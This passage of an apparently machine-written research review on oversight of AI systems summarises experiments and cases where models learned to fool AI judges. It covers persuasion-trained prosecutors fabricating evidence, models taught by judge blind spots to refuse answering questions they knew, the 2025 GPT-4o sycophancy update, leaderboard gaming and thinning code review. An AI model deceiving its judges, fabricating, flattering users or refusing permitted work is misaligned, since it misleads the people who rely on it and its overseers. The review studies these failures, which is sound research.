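Wang mainly wanted to know what determines how quickly a model learns to fool its judge. The speed might depend on the gap in ability between the two, or only on the judge's skill. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that the gap matters, because success in their oversight games depended on it.

To separate them, Wang needed combinations of judge and model with similar gaps but different judges. He measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. To calculate the gap, he converted the judge's AUC and the model's accuracy to log-odds and subtracted the second from the first. The 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.844 against the smaller model, which solved 33% of the problems, for a gap of 2.40. The 7-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.873 against the larger model, which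 solved 61%, for a gap of 1.49.

The first judge lost half of its initial ability to reject wrong answers after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the second. If the gap determined how quickly this happened, the first judge should have taken at least as long as the second, because it had the bigger lead. Another pair chosen in advance showed the same pattern. In both pairs, the judge that declined sooner had the lower AUC, as one would expect if the judge's own skill mattered most.

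Two pairs are weak evidence, and the full set of 12 combinations can't settle whether the gap or the judge's skill better explains how many steps it took to fool a judge. Wang calculates the gap as the judge's skill minus a constant for each model in training, and there were only two such models. Ranking by gap therefore gives the same order as ranking by judge's skill within the seven combinations with the smaller model and within the five with the larger one. Only comparisons across these two groups can distinguish the explanations. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.51 with the judge's skill and 0.15 with the gap, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 0.91.

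The evidence is clearer on how much a model ends up fooling its judge. Better judges lost less of their ability to reject wrong answers (correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14), and within each family of models the larger judge lost less. Size predicted the loss poorly across families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 37%, 67% and 85% of that ability.

Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems almost as well as the model did (58.5% compared with 61%). His results are therefore weak evidence about judges who find the task too hard, the case that matters most for the argument. Kenton and colleagues did train against a weaker judge in 2026, and found that weakening it further made the hacking faster.

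### Persuasion as the whole reward

The judges so far had to decide whether an answer was correct. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for changing another model's mind, regardless of the truth. They used records of trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and drew on a fixed list of evidence. A model with 35 billion parameters played the juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability.

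With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller prosecutor, and from 37 to 86 for the larger. The number of fabricated claims per trial grew from about one to more than six. Training also led the models to make up more facts outside the courtroom, when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist.

Wei and colleagues didn't tell the prosecutors to lie. Across 8,800 trials, fabrication, misrepresentation and logical argument were all among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training increased the use of any that persuaded the juror.

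The researchers also asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. The models got worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, particularly in the middle of a trial. This fits the earlier suggestion that an expert can become persuasive and wrong without intending to deceive. But ignorance doesn't fully explain the dishonesty, because models that Wei and colleagues trained to spot fabrications almost perfectly still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

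Penalising those tactics worked better, cutting their number by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved much less. Distortions of the facts were harder to remove than threats and pressure. The penalty depended on an auditor that could compare each claim with the evidence, and this auditor was the same 35-billion-parameter model that played the juror. It could find the fabrications when Wei and colleagues asked it to look for them, so it was able to detect more than its verdicts as a juror showed.

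This is the most direct demonstration of the incentive claim with AI judges, but it is an extreme case because a prosecutor who must seek a conviction in every trial can't get a higher reward by switching to the right side. The same was true of the consultants who had to defend an assigned answer.

### Which of the judge's mistakes a model learns

A judge's mistakes matter more if they affect work the judge never saw. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) investigated this in 814 training runs. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

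When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model memorised that answer for that question but usually did not learn to fool the judge on other questions. On the training questions, each judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

When a judge doubts answers to a whole category of question, the effect on the trained model spreads much further. One Llama model correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but the judge rejected eleven of the answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a 96% chance of being correct. Yue and Vance had set a strict threshold that failed anything below about 98%, because the judge accepted too many wrong answers at the default one. After training,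 the model refused to answer 98% of the former-capital questions that it had known the answers to but hadn't trained on. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

To check the cause, the researchers set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else. With a fairly lenient judge, the refusal rate was 5% when all twelve answers passed and 90% when all twelve failed. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because all five had the same doubts.

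Rejecting right answers is the mistake that Elasky and colleagues considered less harmful, but it does more damage when the rejections follow a pattern and the model has a safe alternative such as "I don't know". A judge who distrusts unfamiliar methods could teach an expert to stop using them, even on problems where they work best.

When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The model seems to generalise any rewarded pattern it can recognise from the question or from the shape of its own answer. Many of the preferences people showed in earlier studies, such as those for length, confidence or many references, are of this kind. A judge's isolated mistakes should do less damage, at least when a penalty keeps the model close to its original version, as it did here.

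### From short problems to long work, and from AI judges to people

Nobody in these studies tested how often the trained models' answers would fool people, so the error rates may not apply to human judges. The results are mixed even for other AI judges. The wrong answers in Zhou's study fooled models from other companies, but those Wang's models learned to give when trained against the weakest Qwen judge barely fooled a Llama model. A person who added up 5, 8 and 28 would notice that the total isn't 31, but she might not add them up. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment used their full three minutes and still accepted most of the wrong answers.

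The mechanism is more likely than the numbers to carry over to human judges, because training makes the approved kinds of answer more common whoever approves them. With human judges, the developer usually also needs a reward model, so the errors that Gao and his co-authors measured add to the judge's own errors.

These experiments barely test whether approval becomes a worse guide to correctness as tasks get larger, because a GSM8K problem takes a few lines and Yue and Vance's questions have answers of a few words. If anything, the results cast doubt on the claim that approval is a good guide on small tasks. Zhou's judge could solve nearly all of the problems itself, yet it accepted 65% of the wrong answers even before training. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, which also used short tasks, approval was a good guide for a time.

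Zhou's arithmetic suggests one way length could matter. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, because the judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. In Zhou's main experiment, 79% of the answers were wrong at the start and the excess reached 74 percentage points. When the model could reason at length on similar problems, only 16% were wrong and the excess was 9 points.

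Suppose an expert gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. Then 10% of five-step answers are wrong, compared with 64% of fifty-step answers. Approval can therefore exceed quality by much more on the longer task, even if the judge is equally good at spotting wrong answers on both. The divergence claim would then be true, but the limits claim would be at least partly false, because the expert's mistakes would be causing the gap to grow. Accuracy may not fall this fast, since longer lists of requirements made Chen and colleagues' finance tasks only slightly harder. Researchers could test this by repeating Zhou's or Wang's experiment with problems sorted by their number of steps.

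## Observations of paid experts and deployed AI systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers set the expert's reward and decided what the judge could see. Outside the laboratory, people have long paid dentists, mechanics and taxi drivers for services they can't check, and many now rate the answers they get from AI systems. These cases involve real money and real users, but it is harder to tell what caused the results.

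### Services that buyers can't judge

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described what are now called credence goods, whose value buyers can't judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair can't tell whether the old part needed replacing. The mechanic both decides what the car needs and sells it, so he can do too much work, do too little, or charge for work he didn't do.

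An outside observer usually can't tell either. Field experiments get around this by sending out customers whose needs the researchers already know.

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) varied what taxi drivers in Athens would assume about a passenger's knowledge and income. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours. If passengers seemed not to know the local tariffs, the chance of a manipulated bill rose by about 15 percentage points. How rich passengers looked seems to have made no difference.

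The type of cheating thus depended on what the passenger didn't know. The entry on informed oversight warned about this situation, in which the expert can predict where the judge will go wrong. But a taxi driver earns more by driving further, whether or not the passenger is pleased, so the experiment shows that experts exploit ignorance, not that they become more persuasive. A taxi ride is also a small task that any local could check.

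*Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, by Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, reports a later experiment on whether sellers provide more, or charge more, when they expect the buyer not to mind. The buyers were passengers who had little reason to care about the fare. Paid annotators are in a similar position, because they rarely have to live with the consequences of the answers they approve.

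Dentists have to persuade patients to accept treatment, so they are closer to the experts in the argument. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, the patient was a man in his 20s with a recent X-ray and a superficial cavity in one tooth. Swiss guidelines recommend brushing such a tooth regularly and checking the cavity again after a year.

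About 50 of the dentists (28%) recommended treatment anyway, and their recommendations varied widely. On standard visits, dentists recommended needless treatment significantly less often when the patient appeared to have a higher social status. One would expect the opposite if they were charging what people could afford. Perhaps they thought a high-status patient would know more or complain more effectively, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

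Some of these dentists may have sincerely believed in filling small cavities early. However, a 2017 draft by Gottschalk and colleagues reports that dentists with shorter waits for an appointment, a sign of spare capacity, recommended significantly more needless treatment. A sincere belief in early filling wouldn't obviously depend on how busy a dentist is, although less popular dentists may also be less competent.

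### Teachers whom students rate highly

Neither experiment recorded how satisfied the customers were. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) compared customers' ratings, in this case students' ratings of their professors, with later results. They used records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students to professors at random, so better students could not choose certain professors. The academy also required students to take a series of related courses, which provided a later measure of what they had learned.

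Students of professors with higher student ratings tended to do better in the current course, but the ratings poorly predicted how the same students did in later courses. In mathematics, students whose professors got good results in the first course did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. The blogger Chad Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, calls this negative correlation small.

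Students of more senior and experienced mathematics and science professors did worse in those professors' courses but better in later ones. This may be because some professors taught what was on the exam while others taught what students would need afterwards. A student halfway through first-year calculus can tell whether the explanations help with this week's problems, but not whether they will help with next year's engineering courses.

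Approval did track quality, but only the kind students could observe at the time. This supports the divergence claim if we count a course's later effects as part of what a judge would have to check. It also helps separate a judge's lack of time from other limits, because more time to fill in the form wouldn't have told students how they would do next year. The study is weaker evidence for the incentive claim, because it doesn't show that the ratings caused anyone to teach differently.

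### What protects buyers

Most of the dentists gave sound advice to a patient who seemed unable to check it. Markets for credence goods have several safeguards, and some work better in AI training than others.

Liability discourages experts from doing too little work, but not from doing too much. A mechanic who must redo a failed repair at his own expense will take care to fix the car, but he can still replace parts that didn't need replacing, since the car will run just as well. The nearest equivalent in AI training is a penalty for faults found later, for instance by hidden tests. This also fails to discourage unnecessary work, because a program can pass every test and still contain a lot of code it doesn't need.

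Reputation depends on customers finding out how good the service was. A patient with a needless filling won't have a toothache afterwards and may well recommend the dentist to friends. Price competition can also make reputation less effective. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which experts could build up a reputation. There was significantly more fraud when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. Lower prices seem to have discouraged them from competing on quality.

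Training resembles a market in which only reputation counts, because it makes the kinds of answers that past judges liked more common, including those they were wrong to like. The developer also has a reputation and can lose customers over a bad model, but only if somebody notices that the model is bad.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a second opinion helps only if the second expert has different interests. Two dentists who are both short of patients might both recommend an unnecessary filling. Developers can cheaply add more judges or a critic, but Zhou's experiment with three AI judges showed that an AI system can learn to give wrong answers that all of them accept if training rewards it for doing so.

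Patients can also pay one dentist to examine the tooth and another to fill it, so that the first has nothing to gain from recommending a filling. A developer could have one model decide what work is necessary and another do it, and make the first model's reward independent of how much work it recommends. But splitting the work this way removes only the incentive to recommend more of it. The advisers in Stuhlmüller's example had no eye surgery to sell, and they still did best by giving whichever answer the asker liked most.

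Many dentists presumably also give honest advice because they think they should. A model may have a similar disposition to be honest from earlier training, but it is less secure. A fee changes what a dentist gains by giving bad advice, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself, including that disposition.

### The GPT-4o update

These studies had some way to check the truth, such as the dental guidelines or results in later courses. Companies that observe their AI systems in use seldom have one, and they often make several changes at once.

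On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

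OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards, such as for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and for answers that users like. This update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In the earlier model of picking the best-liked answer, this would be like increasing the weight on persuasiveness.

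Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

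As in OpenAI's earlier projects on summaries and instructions, the reward and the A/B test both relied on what people liked, so the test was a poor check on the new reward. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

This is probably the clearest case of the incentive claim in a widely used product, but the evidence has gaps. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the new reward. It also didn't report whether the model's factual answers became less accurate.

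The case suggests that rewarding approval can fail on small tasks, as several of the experiments also suggested. It doesn't support the divergence claim, because a flattering reply to a personal question is usually short. One could object that users might have recognised the flattery if they had thought about it, and that the fault lies with a button people press in a second.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help more with flattery, which people may tire of, than with advice whose faults they never discover. For example, someone who pays too much tax on a chatbot's advice may stay satisfied for years.

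The same difficulty limits what outsiders can learn from cases like this. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because it was obvious. If another update had made the model better at defending wrong answers that users couldn't check, the company might have seen only higher ratings, and there would have been no public account.

### Competing for votes

Developers can also respond to a reward for approval by changing what they build. Chatbot Arena, the voting site that supplied some of Wen and colleagues' training data, scores anonymous models by its visitors' choices between them, and a high score brings a company publicity. The scoring formula is essentially the one developers use to train reward models on comparisons. On the chess rating scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

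In an announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta advertised its April 2025 Llama 4 release with a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this version ranked second, but the version people could download was a different one. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

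LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

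The two versions shared a name and a maker, so the gap between them suggests that tuning for approval can move a model a long way up the ranking. The gap doesn't show that the experimental version was worse at anything. Without testing both versions on questions with known answers, we can't tell how much of the gap came from style and how much from better conversation.

### Correcting for style

The site's operators have tried to measure how much style matters. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to the formula behind the scores. The chance that answer *a* beats answer *b* then depends on

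(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ) + γ*z*,

where *s* is the score of the model that wrote each answer, *z* is a difference in style and γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers divided by their combined length. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as only slightly longer than one of 500, with *z* at 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. They also included headings, bold type and lists.

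With this correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later also corrected for emojis and tone. The experimental version of Maverick dropped again, Grok-3 also dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

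Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke and prefer the one that does it properly. For those requests, the tone is part of a good answer. Length can also be part of a good answer, since one that explains its reasoning is usually longer and may be better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can't separate such cases from padding.

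In the earlier model's terms, the correction estimates the weight on persuasiveness and subtracts its effect. This works for features somebody has thought to count, but it can't remove the appeal of a confident false claim unless somebody first establishes that the claim is false. A developer who knows which features the site corrects for can also look for other features that please voters.

### Entering many versions

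*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's rules gave some companies an advantage. It found that Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4 and that Google tested ten over three months. A company could then publish only the version with the best score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

To test the effect of chance, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. In their simulations, picking the best of many versions raised the score by far more, though they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points with ten versions in one place and about 50 with 20 versions in another.

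LMArena's operators disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. They also said any company may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that the two scores for Cohere's model were within the margin of error.

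They are right about the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each score. But a company that keeps only its best result benefits from chance. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good and their scores equally imprecise, the best would have scored about 22 points too high on average, treating the margins as 95% intervals. The gain is smaller with more votes per version, so the two sides' figures differ partly because they assume different numbers of votes.

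New votes correct only this kind of error. If one of the 27 versions really does please voters more because its answers are more cheerful, more votes will confirm its lead. LMArena said that any substantial gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", which is true only if whatever voters like counts as an improvement. LMArena's operators seem to accept this, since The Decoder quotes them as saying that helping models optimise for millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". That view is reasonable for a chatbot that people use for company or entertainment, but less convincing for medical or legal questions.

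Singh and colleagues also varied how much of a model's training data came from the site. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the style of the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. The model seems to have learned what a particular judge rewards, but LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with an AI judge and doesn't measure how people would vote.

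The site has since tightened its rules. Under a policy published in April (Arena, 2026), a company must confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. This prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 case, but a company can still tune the public version to win votes.

### Twice as many changes to review

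People who vote on a chatbot's answers mostly judge short pieces of work. Software companies have to judge much larger amounts, because AI tools now write much of their code. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the team merges it into the program. In the argument's terms, the programmer and the AI tool are the expert, and the reviewer is the judge.

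*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

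| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though not all of this was necessarily due to AI. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues put the figure at 1.46 times. They looked for signs that developers were gaming the target, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found little. Pull requests got larger, and output rose as each developer used the tools more, not when the company announced the target.

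The share of pull requests that undid earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly. He et al. also describe the share merged as essentially flat, although the table shows a modest decline. Both results are compatible with the tools writing good code, because reviewers can reasonably approve more good code without comment, and the team will have little to undo.

They are also what we would expect if reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Based on the figures in the table, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

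A merge means the judge approved the change, so the share of changes merged can't show whether they still deserve approval. Reverts are better evidence, but a team reverts a faulty change only if someone notices the fault. Suppose 4% of changes used to be faulty and the team noticed and reverted half of them. If 8% are now faulty and the team notices only a quarter, it still reverts 2% of all changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out that quality suffered.

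Some of He and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers didn't just approve AI code without checking it carefully. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, got about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. But the researchers couldn't observe how the company assigned these labels, which may favour safer changes, and the comparison can't detect a decline in attention that affects all code equally.

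Other records suggest that attention may be declining for all code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter since early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. Human reviewers also looked at AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

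*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests (accepted code changes) that people wrote with AI tools had received no review or comment from anyone but their author. Contributors who had written little of the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This suggests that reviewers were not concentrating on the riskiest work, though newcomers may have chosen simpler tasks.

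These studies show how much reviewing people did, but not how many faults they missed, because none independently checked a sample of the code. A company could estimate the missed faults by randomly sampling a few hundred merged changes from before and after it adopted the tools, hiding their dates, and paying experienced engineers to look for faults without a time limit. It would need to compare changes of similar size and purpose, because otherwise more faults might only mean that developers had taken on harder work.

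## Experiments that help the judge check

If judges approve bad work because they run short of attention, time and understanding, they should make fewer mistakes when they have less to check. Researchers have tried to reduce how much a judge must check at once by dividing the work among many judges, adding a critic to help the judge, and training the expert against an opponent that is rewarded when the judge rejects the expert's answer.

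### One judge for each step

Ought, the organisation behind the eye surgery example, called its method factored evaluation. People break up the job of judging someone else's work, rather than the work itself. In the 2019 experiments, a judge decided which of two experts had correctly described a music critic's opinion of an album. Both experts had read the review, but one was trying to win with a wrong answer. The judge could read no more than 650 characters, roughly a short paragraph, so she never saw the whole review.

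The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and the experts couldn't misquote the review. Each question produced another pair of competing answers, and a new judge with the same limits had to choose between them. This continued until every judge could decide without asking anything.

The work multiplied quickly. If every judge asks six questions, three levels of questions require 258 more verdicts. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 questions for over two months without reaching an answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on one line of questioning and concede the rest, as in the prime-counting debate. This limits the work, but it brings back the obfuscated arguments problem, because the honest expert has to know which line contains the error. Ought concluded that it hadn't yet shown the method worked reliably.

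Ought (2020) ran a simpler experiment in which an expert laid out the whole argument in advance. The expert made a claim about a Roger Ebert film review, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations, and supported it with smaller claims and quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined each step. Each judge then saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

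People who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 11 of 49 main claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its overall accuracy was 69%. Accuracy was 65% when the quotes supported the main claim directly, with no smaller claims in between, but the sample was too small to show whether the smaller claims helped.

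These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose its cut-offs after seeing the data. The chosen rule in effect rejected a claim if a single judge rated any step less than about 23% likely. A less extreme rule was 59% accurate, while rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

Requiring every step to pass also means rejecting a larger share of sound arguments as arguments get longer. If judges wrongly doubt one sound step in ten, they will reject 34% of sound arguments with four steps and 88% of those with twenty. Asking several people about each step makes such mistakes rarer, but the error rate per step would have to keep falling as arguments get longer to stop the rejection rate from rising.

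Under the less extreme rule, nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But he was excited by its artistic treatment of history, and no step connected his excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, and the review contained no sentence about what the argument lacked.

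Another false claim was that a film's activists were high-school students. Quotes that called them "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The clues to their real age were scattered across the review, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a 200-character quote.

So the steps were short but still hard to judge. Dividing the work saved each judge time and attention but did much less to help them understand it. The experiment supports the limits claim only weakly, because judges who saw quotes also had evidence that judges who performed at chance did not.

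In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise novels by dividing the task. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each stage quickly without having read the novel. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books. The method has difficulty with links between distant parts of a book. A remark in chapter two may matter only because of what happens in chapter twenty, and someone judging a summary of chapter two can't know that it should have kept the remark.

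### Judgement that remains in the parts

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a more general doubt about dividing up tasks. They consider a plan in which AI systems do the research that establishes whether the next AI system is safe. Much of this research consists of tasks that look clear-cut, such as testing a model for bad behaviour, but require someone to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation and how to interpret what the model does. People may be consistently wrong about such things, and dividing the work into smaller tasks doesn't change that.

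Somebody also has to combine the results. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. All five will miss it about 0.03% of the time if the misses are independent, but 20% of the time if they all miss it for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues expect the true figure to be hard to judge, because research by copies of one AI system shares assumptions, methods and training data. The conclusion could be badly overconfident even if every individual result is right within its stated uncertainty.

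Ought avoided this problem by treating each argument as a chain that fails if one link fails. That suits a proof or a calculation, but not a body of overlapping evidence. Bowkis and colleagues believe that existing proposals, including debate, have no good way to handle such evidence. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies least to work that divides cleanly, such as a set of accounts. Where it does apply, division would fail even if the limits claim is correct, because the step that combines the parts is as hard to check as the original work.

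### Critics for human judges

A critic directs the judge to the part of the work that matters, without breaking the work up. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the flaws in their own answers were also harder to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The critic sometimes invented bugs, though less often when a person worked with it.

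These results are fairly good evidence for the limits claim because the experiments tested it directly, by keeping the work the same and helping the judge check it. However, they measured the number of flaws found and don't show whether help matters more on longer work.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a broader kind of help in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used sandwiching, in which a model knows more than one group of people and less than another. They tested whether the first group could use the model to do as well as the second, whose answers serve as the ground truth. On two sets of questions, people who could chat with an unreliable model did better than the model alone or people alone. But they may have done so without checking the model's answers, as Recchia and colleagues suspect of such results.

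### When a critique helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when a critic helps. A strong model wrote an answer and a weaker one judged whether it was right. In the consultancy condition, the strong model also defended its answer. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model first decided whether it agreed and then argued for that view. The comparison is fairer than in the experiments that assigned half the consultants to the wrong side, because here the consultant defended an answer it had chosen and the critic was free to agree.

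They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages one score for how well the judge identifies right answers and another for how well it identifies wrong ones. This measure penalises judges who approve every answer. If 60% of answers are right, such a judge is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375.

The 2026 paper covered five pairings of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of them and made no clear difference in the other two. In June, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on mathematics. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 in all eight.

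| Expert and judge | Problems | Answer alone | Answer with its author's defence | Answer with one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
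| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes among the eight pairings because they compare debate with consultancy. The results are weaker when debate is compared with the simplest form of reward modelling, in which the judge sees only the answer. Against that baseline, full debate was 15 to 19 points better in three pairings, 5 points better in a fourth, and about as good or worse in the other four. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy only because the author's defence had misled it in consultancy. It did as well with the answer alone as with debate.

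The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain on programming problems in the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better with consultancy. A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose, by about 11 points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 in that Qwen pairing.

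In the three pairings with large gains, debate helped mostly by reducing false positives. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers after debate than after consultancy, and rejected about as many right ones.

### A small thing to check

One of the programming problems shows how a critic can do this. The program had to build a tree, a structure that branches out from one point called the root. Each point has a subtree, made up of itself and everything that branches off below it. The problem specified the number of points, *n*, and the sum of all the subtree sizes, *s*.

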